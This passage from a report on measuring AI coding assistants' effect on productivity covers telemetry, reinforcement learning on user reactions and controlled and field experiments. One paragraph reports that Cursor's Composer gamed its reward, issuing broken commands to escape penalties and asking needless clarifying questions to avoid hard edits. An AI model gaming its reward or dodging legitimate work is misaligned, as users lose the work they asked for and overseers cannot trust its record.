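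Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion also depends on what she is doing when it arrives. Participants accepted only about 11% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing a comment to prompt Copilot. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues later used the same recordings to train a model that predicts acceptance (*When to Show a Suggestion?*, 2023). The model was right 62% of the time using telemetry alone and 84% of the time with the participants' activity labels added.

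### The net time of a suggestion

*When to Show a Suggestion?* also sets out what a suggestion would have to do to save time. The arithmetic is that of checking a whole task, with corrections added. Suppose a piece of code takes W seconds to write by hand. The programmer spends r seconds reading a suggestion for it, then either accepts it, with probability p, and spends e seconds correcting it, or writes the code herself. Leaving aside any wait for the suggestion, and assuming that a rejected suggestion neither helps nor hinders her writing, her expected time is:

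r + p·e + (1 − p)·W

Subtracting this from W gives the time saved. If s stands for W − e, the seconds that an accepted suggestion saves after corrections, the result is:

net time saved per suggestion shown = p·s − r

The programmer spends time r reading every suggestion that appears but saves time s only when she accepts one. Showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if p, the probability that she accepts it, is greater than r/s.

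The following three cases are invented. In each, the assistant has 100 possible suggestions, and reading one takes 3 seconds.

| | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Saved per acceptance | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 100 | 30 | 30% | 15 seconds | 450 − 300 = +150 seconds |
| Show the likelier half | 50 | 25 | 50% | 15 seconds | 375 − 150 = +225 seconds |
| Show 100 trivial suggestions | 100 | 60 | 60% | 4 seconds | 240 − 300 = −60 seconds |

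If the assistant hides half of its suggestions, the programmer loses five that she would have accepted, which would have saved her 75 seconds, but she spends 150 fewer seconds reading. If it offers trivial suggestions, perhaps closing brackets and obvious variable names, she accepts them at twice the rate of the first case but works more slowly than she would with the assistant switched off. A vendor that judged these designs by acceptance rate would choose the trivial suggestions, even though that is the only design that wastes her time.

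Checking suggestions after accepting them can change the result without changing the log. If each of the 30 acceptances in the first case needed five more seconds of inspection afterwards, s would fall from 15 to 10 and there would be no gain.

Vendors rely on acceptance anyway because p is the only part of the formula that telemetry measures well. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long programmers would spend checking a suggestion, and their best model explained only 13% of the variation. Estimating s is even harder because it includes W, which is counterfactual.

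### What happens when acceptance becomes the target

The second case in the table resembles something vendors do. *When to Show a Suggestion?* tests a filter that hides suggestions a programmer will probably reject, using two weeks of logs from 535 Microsoft staff who wrote Python and saw 168,807 suggestions. A cautious setting would have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. A less cautious setting would have hidden 53%, of which they had rejected 91%.

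Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the bolder setting would have raised acceptance from 22.5% to 45.6%, but warn that this is probably an overestimate. Their figures imply about 38%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the filter hides 53, including about five that programmers had accepted, which leaves 18 acceptances among 47 suggestions. That would still be a large improvement, but it comes from replaying old logs, not from a live test. GitHub put a simple version of the idea into Copilot and reported higher acceptance. As Mozannar and colleagues note, only a user study could show whether the filter makes anyone more productive.

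Ziegler and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Acceptance rate is easy to inflate. They give the example of splitting every suggestion in two and offering the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. A programmer who used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions would now accept 30 of 100 first halves and then all 30 second halves. Her acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 46% (60 of 130), but she would end up with the same code.

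An assistant can come to favour very short suggestions without anyone intending it. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on the Microsoft logs to predict how likely a programmer was to accept a given suggestion. They then took the known correct answers to the 164 HumanEval problems and had the model score every opening fragment of each, from the first token to the complete solution. Ideally, the complete solution would score highest. When the prompt already contained some of the code, the highest-scoring fragment fell within the first fifth of the answer for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. An assistant that used these scores to choose its suggestions would often offer code that was correct but too short to be much use. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, so some of the bias may come from the kinds of suggestions Copilot made at the time.

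*Full Line Code Completion* (2024), a JetBrains paper, mentions "characters per opportunity", a metric from the vendor Codeium. Splitting suggestions in two would not raise this metric much, because the total number of accepted characters stays the same, but long-winded code would raise it.

### Experiments and training on live users

A/B tests avoid some of these problems, and those that measure time can also capture drawbacks that acceptance doesn't measure. In Google's 2022 trial of an internal completion model, which Mozannar and colleagues cite in the CUPS paper, "coding iteration time", the time developers take over a round of coding, fell by 6%. GitHub had reported a much larger effect, a halving of task time, from an experiment with a single set task.

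Most published tests of autocomplete instead measure how often developers accept suggestions, and Cursor has also trained its model on that acceptance data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which covers the model Cursor released in September 2025. Tab is Cursor's autocomplete, which then handled more than 400 million requests a day. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

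In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. An earlier version of Copilot similarly used a separate filter, which scored each suggestion using 11 facts about the situation and dropped those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the main model to learn when not to make a suggestion.

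Training of this kind needs fresh data, because users' reactions to an old model don't show how well the current one works. Cursor therefore released each slightly changed model to its users, collected their reactions and trained it again. Each cycle took between an hour and a half and two hours.

The simplified reward has the same form as the net-time formula, with the break-even acceptance rate, r/s, fixed at 25%. If reading a suggestion takes 3 seconds, that rate is right for one that saves 12 seconds. It is much too low for the trivial suggestions in the table, which save 4 seconds each and need a 75% acceptance rate to break even. At 60%, they lose time but still receive a sizable reward. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should reduce this problem.

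Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) while seeing a fifth fewer. Provided the accepted suggestions were as useful as the old ones, users got the same benefit with less reading and fewer interruptions. Cursor's announcement has no figures for the time users saved or how long the accepted code lasted, and both would be needed to rule out a shift towards easy suggestions.

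### Two suggestions side by side

Acceptance rates from different products are hard to compare because the users, their projects and when suggestions appear all differ. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by showing the same programmer two suggestions at once. Its free VS Code extension sends the programmer's code to two models and displays both suggestions in grey, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab for the upper one or Shift+Tab for the lower one, or keeps typing to accept neither. Choosing a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it.

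To keep the comparison fair, the extension shows the two models' suggestions in random order, because people might favour whichever is on top. It also waits until both are ready, so that a fast model gains no advantage by appearing first. Programmers were less likely to choose either suggestion when the pair arrived late, so the researchers paired quick models more often, which cut the typical delay from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. That is still much longer than the 400 milliseconds JetBrains reports for its own model. Because both suggestions appear together, the ranking also leaves out speed, which matters a good deal in a real product.

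Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models to 1,642 users and collected 11,604 votes. Even counted in pairs, the suggestions outnumbered the votes by nearly 200 to one. The votes come from the unusual cases in which at least one suggestion was good enough to take, so they don't measure which model interrupts people less the rest of the time.

To turn the votes into a ranking, Chi and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for estimating the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. Each model i gets a strength βᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is:

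e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 0.4 higher than its opponent's wins about 60% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, including votes on pairs of models that were rarely compared.

DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest of the ten models. All ten are now old, and the comparison with other rankings is now more useful than the ranking itself. Chi and colleagues made that comparison using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and around zero when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and 0.48 with its general ranking. With three benchmarks that score answers automatically, it was between −0.15 and 0.10.

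With only ten models, even a correlation of 0.62 falls just short of statistical significance, so the exact order of these figures may be partly due to chance. The votes are better evidence that the type of work matters. Only 18% of the tasks in Copilot Arena were algorithm puzzles like those in many benchmarks. Win rates between models often changed when votes on those puzzles were compared with votes on the visible and server-side parts of applications. In that comparison, 31% of the win rates shifted by a large margin, compared with fewer than 7% between Python and all other languages. Small models tended to do better on work that resembled the benchmarks, possibly because they had trained on too much of it.

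Copilot Arena records which of two suggestions a programmer prefers, and the median vote took seven seconds. The RealHumanEval experiment found that the suggestions programmers prefer do not always make them work faster, and Chi and colleagues advise against treating their Copilot Arena ranking as the only measure of a model's quality.

### When agents write whole changes

Agents also leave logs, but without a simple sequence of suggestions shown and accepted. The developer may correct the agent's edits by hand, ask for another attempt or abandon them. Counting the agent's output is easy but not very informative. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, reports that the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines of code a week with it, while users at the 90th percentile generate about 9,000. The heavy users may be getting a great deal done, or they may be asking for the same feature repeatedly.

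Cursor tries to measure usefulness more closely with its "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. This extends GitHub's earlier measure of persistence from single suggestions to whole changes. It is also more reliable than developers' own estimates, such as those in a survey of 57 developers by Vukovic and colleagues, where many said they kept between 25% and 50% of AI-generated code. Retention can still overstate usefulness when bad code survives because nobody reads it, or understate it when good code is removed because a team changes its plans or the developer only wanted a quick prototype.

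Cursor also counts how often users send a dissatisfied reply. It used both measures to test semantic search, which lets an agent look for code by meaning instead of by exact wording. According to ZenML's summary of the results (2025), agents answered questions about code 12.5% more accurately with the new search. Among real users, code retention rose by only 0.3%, or 2.6% in large codebases, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 2.2%. The effect was probably smaller in real use because many everyday requests need no difficult search. GitHub reported a similarly modest effect when it gave its own agent semantic search. Tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality (*Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search*, 2026).

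Some of the most useful findings from agent logs concern simple faults. In *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, examines how the agent searched for text. The agent wrote 26.1% of its search patterns in the wrong form, and those searches failed without an error message. It then spent about five extra steps recovering each time, for instance by opening files one by one. Adding one line to the tool's instructions cut the share of faulty patterns to 0.3%.

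Developers can also reject a model without commenting. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* describes a Cursor engineer whose job includes finding out why people switch to another model halfway through a task. His team had noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. Switching is a promising signal because it takes effort, although a developer may also switch to save money.

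Cursor now trains its own agent model, Composer, on users' reactions, much as it trained Tab. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in an A/B test the trained version's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The trained version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the improvement in users' reactions.

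Goodhart's law soon applied to Cursor's training of Composer too. Cursor at first threw away training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and escape the penalty. Later, when part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. This was harder to spot because asking is often the right thing to do, so an agent that avoids difficult work can look careful in a log. The share of responses that contained any edits kept falling until Cursor changed the reward.

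As tasks get longer, logs will record user reactions less often. GitHub's early Copilot users saw about 22 suggestions per hour of work and responded to every one, even if only by continuing to type. Composer's users typically react to an edit within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect that agents working in the background will hear from people only every few hours. They hope each reaction will be more useful because the user will be judging a finished result. However, the user will also have more to read before judging it, and the log will show those hours of reading only as a pause, if it shows them at all.

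## Laboratory experiments with set tasks

Usage logs record what developers do with an assistant, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. The most direct way to find out is to give everyone the same task and randomly assign who gets the assistant. The RealHumanEval experiment did this with short Python tasks, mainly to compare models. Other researchers have used a wider variety of tasks to test whether people finish sooner with an assistant. Their results range from no clear difference to a reduction in time of more than half.

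### The first experiments with Copilot

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) asked 24 people, ten of them undergraduates, to write Python programs in VS Code. According to *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), each person did one task with Copilot and the others with IntelliSense, the editor's older completion feature. Copilot did not clearly improve the time taken or the success rate, but 19 of the 24 preferred it and cited saving time as a benefit.

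Copilot gave participants a starting point and saved them some web searching. But half of them had trouble understanding and changing the code it wrote, and some lost time debugging it. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. Its finding that people can prefer an assistant without working faster is better supported, because RealHumanEval found much the same two years later.

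Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found a far larger effect. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers through the website Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot, with a one-minute video on how to use it. The other 50 worked without Copilot but could use anything else, including web search. Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript, a program that receives a request for a file and returns the file or an error code. The researchers timed each participant from when they received a copy of the project until their code first passed all 12 tests.

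Developers who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The much-quoted claim that Copilot makes developers 55.8% faster comes from this result, but 55.8% is the reduction in time, which means they worked more than twice as fast. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, so the data are consistent with anything from a useful gain to a very large one.

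Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey, so the comparison leaves out 10 people from the Copilot group and 15 from the control group. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the people who finish may differ. The comparison understates the gain if the slowest people without Copilot gave up, and overstates it if people with Copilot gave up when its code went wrong. Slow workers had little reason to carry on, because the pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 after two and a half hours. All four people who took more than 300 minutes were in the control group, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

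The task suited Copilot very well. The instructions called the server a "toy", and it never had to handle a real network connection. The instructions appeared as a comment in one of the project's code files, so a participant who wrote the server in that file gave Copilot a complete specification in its prompt. Small web servers are also a common exercise, and the model's training data probably included many of them. The tests were visible from the start, so participants could easily check whether a suggestion worked. They had no old code to understand and no colleagues to satisfy, and nobody judged the quality of their code. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, but the choice of task probably matters more to the result than who employed them.

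### A more realistic task at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) looked for a task closer to a Google engineer's daily work than the toy server. In the summer of 2024, they gave 96 of the company's engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines. The engineers had to add a service that recorded messages from a fictional product in Google's internal storage. This meant finding their way around unfamiliar code, following company standards, and updating the files that control how the program is built and tested. Half the engineers turned on three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and another that edits code on written request. The other half turned all three off.

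Nearly everyone finished, taking an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 minutes without it. That is a difference of 16%, but the researchers' best estimate of the saving is 21%. The estimates differ because the researchers compared the logarithms of the times, which reduces the effect of a few very long sessions, and adjusted for differences between the engineers. The 95% interval runs from a 40% saving in time to a 3% increase (−0.51 to 0.03 on the logarithmic scale).

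Adjusting for differences between engineers mattered because, by chance, the AI group had more heavy coders. In that group, 44% spent at least five hours a day coding, compared with 28% of the control group, and such people were faster at the task with or without AI. Adjusting for coding hours and seniority reduced the estimated saving from 26%, which was statistically significant, to 21%, which was not. Writers can therefore cite the paper to say that Google's trial "found an effect" or "found no effect", although the two estimates are close. The estimates are imprecise because individual times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, and 96 people are too few to average out that much variation.

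Paradis and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Peng's mainly to the participants, since freelancers on Upwork probably vary more in skill than Google's staff. They may be right, but the task and the tools also differed, and the two experiments cannot show which of the three differences explains the gap. Google was also testing its own product. The features were already in general use at the company, so some of the control group had to work without tools they normally relied on, which may have slowed them down.

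The two trials' results also seem to differ on who benefits most. Peng and colleagues report larger gains for less experienced programmers, while the Google trial found slightly larger gains for senior staff. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the trials only weakly support the common belief that assistants help beginners most.

### When another developer takes over the code

Time saved in writing code can be lost if the next developer finds the code hard to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a two-phase experiment that ran from October 2024 to January 2025. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to a recipe-finding application written in Java, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, new volunteers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first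 phase, without AI.

The 40 people who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the 35 who extended code written without AI took a median of 173. These medians suggest that the AI-assisted code was easier to work with, but the 95% interval for the difference includes no difference at all, running from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The quality of the finished code was almost the same. CodeHealth, an automatic score that marks code down for features known to make it hard to understand, averaged 8.49 out of 10 for one group and 8.44 for the other. In both groups, tests covered about 70% of the code.

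This is some reassurance for anyone who expects AI-assisted code to burden colleagues, but it does not rule out a moderate harm. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they got 75. Two thirds of the people they assigned to this phase never submitted a working solution. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants worked in more than one sitting. The researchers asked them to estimate their working time to the nearest half hour and mostly used those estimates instead of the recorded times.

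The averages do not show some differences in the code. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complicated function more complicated in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for the other group. They also removed such complications more often, in 20% of cases compared with 9%. The CodeHealth score also does not penalise volume. One participant in the first phase pushed AI to its limit and added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500. Roughly 90% of the added lines were comments, tests and a large styling library, and the result had the second-highest score of that phase.

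In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for developers with AI, but assignment was random only in the second phase. In the first, Borg and colleagues gave AI to volunteers who already liked working with it, partly because people told to work without their usual tools may use them anyway. The AI group also had more Java beginners and fewer experts. The 30.7% difference therefore reflects differences between the developers as well as the use of AI.

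### Learning an unfamiliar library

Developers often use assistants for work they do not yet know how to do, and may finish it without learning much. Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured both speed and learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two exercises: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records while handling missing ones.

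All participants were given written instructions and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant beside the code, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had access to their work and could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, all participants took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, a statistically significant difference. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not significant. Everyone with AI completed both exercises, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

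The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging. The median participant with AI encountered one error during the exercises, compared with three in the control group. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by fixing their own errors. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors independently of AI access, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

The assistant saved little time even though it could write the whole solution. Screen recordings showed that some people spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. Nine participants pasted the assistant's code into their files and finished fastest. Another nine retyped it by hand. They took about as long as people without AI and scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns.

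| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Questions at first, then it wrote the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeated requests to debug or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| It wrote code, then explained it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Requests for code and explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

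The control group took about 23 minutes. People who asked only about concepts took about as long and scored about as well on the quiz, while those who delegated everything finished a few minutes sooner but learned much less. However, the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to work. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with, and might have done well on the quiz however they used the assistant.

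The same problem affects a similar result outside programming, from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). Participants worked on logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse once it was gone, but people who ask for help may be those who find the puzzles harder.

Shen and Tamkin's main comparison does not have this weakness, because they assigned the assistant at random. But participants took the quiz straight after the exercises, and none of them needed Trio for their job, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would close after a few weeks of real use. The model is also old, and a current agent could do both exercises from a single request. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with such an agent, but they did not test this.

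### How the choice of task changes the answer

Before the main study, Shen and Tamkin ran a pilot with 20 people in which the AI group was significantly faster. Within the time limit, 90% of that group finished both exercises, compared with 60% of the control group. The recordings showed people without AI struggling with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, such as the rules for inserting values into text. The researchers added hints on these points, and in the main study the AI group was no longer significantly faster.

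Chance may explain part of the change in results, since the pilot had just 20 people. But there was also reason to expect a change, because the assistant had been helping people past an obstacle that the hints removed for everyone. Shen and Tamkin added the hints to measure learning more cleanly, but the hints probably also changed the result on speed.

The table compares the main results. It includes an experiment at ANZ Bank that Borg and colleagues summarise, in which about 100 people did algorithm exercises in Python.

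| Experiment | Set task | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | Short Python programs | No clear saving |
| Peng and colleagues | A new toy web server | 56% (interval 21% to 89%) |
| ANZ Bank | Algorithm exercises | 42% |
| Paradis and colleagues | A change to ten unfamiliar files | 21% (interval −3% to 40%) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Two exercises with a new library | About 2 minutes, not significant |

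A little arithmetic shows how far the task alone could spread such results. Let a be the share of a task's time that goes into writing code the assistant can produce, and g the fraction of that writing time it removes. Let c be the extra time spent on prompting, reading and correcting, as a share of the time the whole task would take by hand. Then:

share of time saved = a × g − c

If the assistant removes three quarters of the writing time, g is 0.75. A small new program might be 80% writing and need little checking (c = 5%), for a saving of 55%. A change to an unfamiliar system might be 40% writing, with c at 10%, for a saving of 20%. A fix in a large project might be only 20% writing and need careful checking (c = 20%), so the developer would lose 5%. These invented figures produce most of the spread in the table, plus a slowdown, without any change in the quality of the tool.

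The experiments also differed in their tools and participants, and Peng's interval overlaps with Google's between 21% and 40%, so some of the disagreement may be chance. The wider literature fits the idea that the task matters. In a systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) point to large time savings on an exercise designed by researchers, no significant saving in part of a study of realistic maintenance, and a slowdown on real issues from developers' own projects. They also found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using about five, and judged the studies too varied to combine into one average. A direct test would keep the developers and tools the same across several kinds of task and randomly assign use of the assistant within each kind.

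### What a set task controls and what it leaves out

The main advantage of a set task is that everyone does the same work, so developers cannot choose tasks that suit the assistant. This has become more important with agents. Some developers in a later METR experiment said that they attempted different types of task when they had agents, favouring those that AI does well (METR, 2026). With a set task, researchers can also test whether the result works and watch recordings to see how developers spent their time.

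Because people work at very different speeds, an experiment can have each person work both with and without AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes such a crossover design. On the first of two days, one group of engineers worked without AI in the morning and with an agent in the afternoon, while the other group did the reverse. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between fast and slow workers. But nobody can do the same task twice without remembering the answer, so the researchers had to write pairs of similar tasks, and any difference in difficulty within a pair adds error.

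Keeping the control group away from AI is becoming harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. This makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any real effect. The researchers moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens and confirm that the control group had complied. Experiments that people do at home without such checks deserve less trust, especially when the results show no difference.

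Time limits also complicate comparisons of speed. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave developers 25 minutes for tasks in Python and Java. Those with AI completed more of every part, but this doesn't show how much sooner they would have finished. Only 14 people worked without AI, compared with 62 who had it.

Even well-run set tasks usually involve code that the participants have never seen. By contrast, the experienced developers in METR's first experiment had worked on their projects for five years on average, as Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Such familiarity speeds up writing and checking code. Set tasks also tend to end when the tests pass, before any review or maintenance. "Echoes of AI" went further than most experiments by passing the code on to one more developer.

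Lasting effects on skill are even harder to study this way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale at which people now use AI, and that usage logs cover that scale but do not record learning. Shen and Tamkin's quiz gave a clear result, but only for 52 people and one library. To find out whether junior developers at a company are learning less, someone would have to test them repeatedly over months or years, ideally with some of them working without AI for part of that time.

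A set task can measure how much faster developers work with an assistant, but not how much more valuable their work becomes. If an assistant mainly helps a developer by letting her try three designs instead of one, completion time won't show that benefit. It also won't show whether she spends the time she saves building something nobody needs.

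## Field experiments inside companies

Some companies have given an assistant to randomly chosen developers and tracked their ordinary work. These developers keep their usual codebase, reviewers and deadlines, often for months, so the results reflect real work better than those from a set task. But output varies widely from week to week, and developers given an assistant may ignore it.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three field experiments with 4,867 developers in total. They took place at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture, and an electronics manufacturer that the researchers describe only as a Fortune 100 company, one of the 100 largest in the United States. All three tested Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it was an autocomplete tool. The companies ran the experiments to decide whether to adopt it, and nobody registered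 an analysis plan beforehand. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns Copilot's maker.

### How each company assigned Copilot

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| What chance decided | Who got access, by person or by team | Who got access, by person | When each team got access |
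| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training, managers' support | None |

Microsoft emailed about half of the developers in its trial an invitation to use Copilot, but only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. About 0.5% of the control group had access because they worked on related products. As AI coding tools became better known, other developers in the control group asked for Copilot too, so Microsoft ended the trial early. As a result, both groups worked largely without Copilot for most of the trial.

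At Accenture, uptake levelled off at just over 60% within two months, and only one control developer started early. The manufacturer invited every team in random order within about six weeks, which left only a short time to compare teams with and without access.

The gap in use persisted at first after the control groups got access. In January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's original Copilot group had tried it, compared with 64.0% of the controls. At Accenture, the figures in April 2024 were 69.4% and 24.4%. The later months therefore still gave Cui and colleagues some useful data.

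### Being offered a tool and using it

The simplest analysis compares everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not. This measures the effect of the offer, which a manager needs to know before making an assistant available but optional. It understates the effect of using the tool, because many people who are offered it never use it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back selection effects.

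There is a way to estimate the effect of use without giving up the benefits of random assignment. Suppose, to take an invented example, that the offered group completes 8% more tasks than the control group. In the offered group 60% use the tool, and 25% of the control group have found a way to use it too. Then:

effect of use = difference in output / difference in use = 0.08 / (0.60 − 0.25) ≈ 23%

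Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about 25% of each group would use the tool with or without an offer, and about 40% would not use it either way. The offer changes whether the remaining 35% use the tool, so the whole difference in output must come from them.

This method assumes that the offer affects output only by getting people to use the tool. That may not hold in Accenture's trial, because the offer came with a training session and encouragement from managers. If the extra attention alone made people complete 1% more tasks, the estimated effect of the tool would rise by about 3 percentage points (0.01/0.35). The method also assumes that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from using the tool, and that users don't affect the control group, such as by sending colleagues more code to review. Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to people who used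 the tool because of the offer. Enthusiasts who would have used it anyway may gain more or less.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors. A standard error is the typical size of such an error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. According to the published appendix by Cui and colleagues, the offer increased the number of pull requests by an estimated 3.9% (standard error 3.8) in the months before Microsoft's control group got access. The estimated effect of using the assistant was 22% (standard error 22), or 20% (standard error 14) when combined with data from the same period at Accenture. None of these results is statistically significant.

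### What the trials found

Cui and colleagues also used data from the later months to get a more precise answer, giving more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed more in their use of Copilot. The table shows the estimated effects of using Copilot, with standard errors in brackets. A build is an attempt to turn the code into a working program.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Combined |
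|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) | +26% (10) |
| Commits | +18% (11) | −4% (22) | No data | +14% (10) |
| Builds | +23% (14) | +92% (27) | No data | +38% (13) |
| Build success rate | −1% (4) | −17% (7) | No data | −6% (4) |

The widely quoted claim that Copilot users complete 26% more tasks comes from the combined figure for pull requests. The estimated increase is 26.08% with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Copilot probably helped, but the trials don't show whether the gain was modest or large.

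The estimate is less firm than one might expect from a total of 4,867 developers. It weights each company's result by its precision. Based on the standard errors, Microsoft's result gets 64% of the weight and Accenture's gets 30%. The manufacturer employed 62% of the developers, but its result gets only 6% of the weight because its comparison was so short.

The result also depends on how the researchers weighted the weeks. Without the weighting, the combined estimate falls to 19%, with a standard error of 15, and is no longer significant. The weighting is well justified, because a week in which both groups use Copilot equally provides no information about its effect, but relying on it makes the result less secure.

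Accenture had also started an earlier trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees, including 42% of the developers taking part. Some usage records for the remaining 204 are missing. Cui and colleagues filled the gaps with assumptions and estimated that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39%, but with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

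The researchers also used a method that doesn't rely on random assignment. Difference-in-differences compares the change in output among people who adopt a tool with the change over the same period among those who have not. With this method, the estimated combined gain was only 6%, with 8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture and 2% at the manufacturer. Selection effects could make a company's own estimate too high or too low if it uses this method, though chance may explain part of the disagreement between the two methods here.

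The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate for pull requests rose by about 10% in relative terms, but comments, conflicts between changes and time to completion did not clearly change. At Accenture, the number of builds nearly doubled, but a smaller share succeeded. Cui and colleagues say this may be because developers were accepting suggestions and then running builds to see whether they worked.

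Developers who complete 26% more tasks in the same hours spend about 21% less time on each. That saving is well below the 56% in Peng and colleagues' laboratory experiment and matches the best estimate from Google's more realistic task. One would expect a smaller gain at work, because coding is only part of the job and Copilot is poorly suited to some of it.

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller trial, which recruited engineers at a large software company and randomly assigned those new to Copilot to use it or go without it for three weeks. Merged pull requests did not change significantly, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). But only 35 people in the Copilot group and 29 in the control group followed their instructions and completed the study, far too few to rule out a gain like the one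 at Microsoft. The Copilot users came to like AI coding tools more and find them more useful, but their trust in the tools did not change significantly.

### Newer and more senior developers

Of the three companies in Cui's study, only Microsoft supplied data on experience. The researchers divided its developers at the median length of service, which was between two and four years. Pull requests rose by an estimated 39% among newer staff and 13% among longer-serving staff. When the researchers grouped developers by job level instead, the estimated increases were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones.

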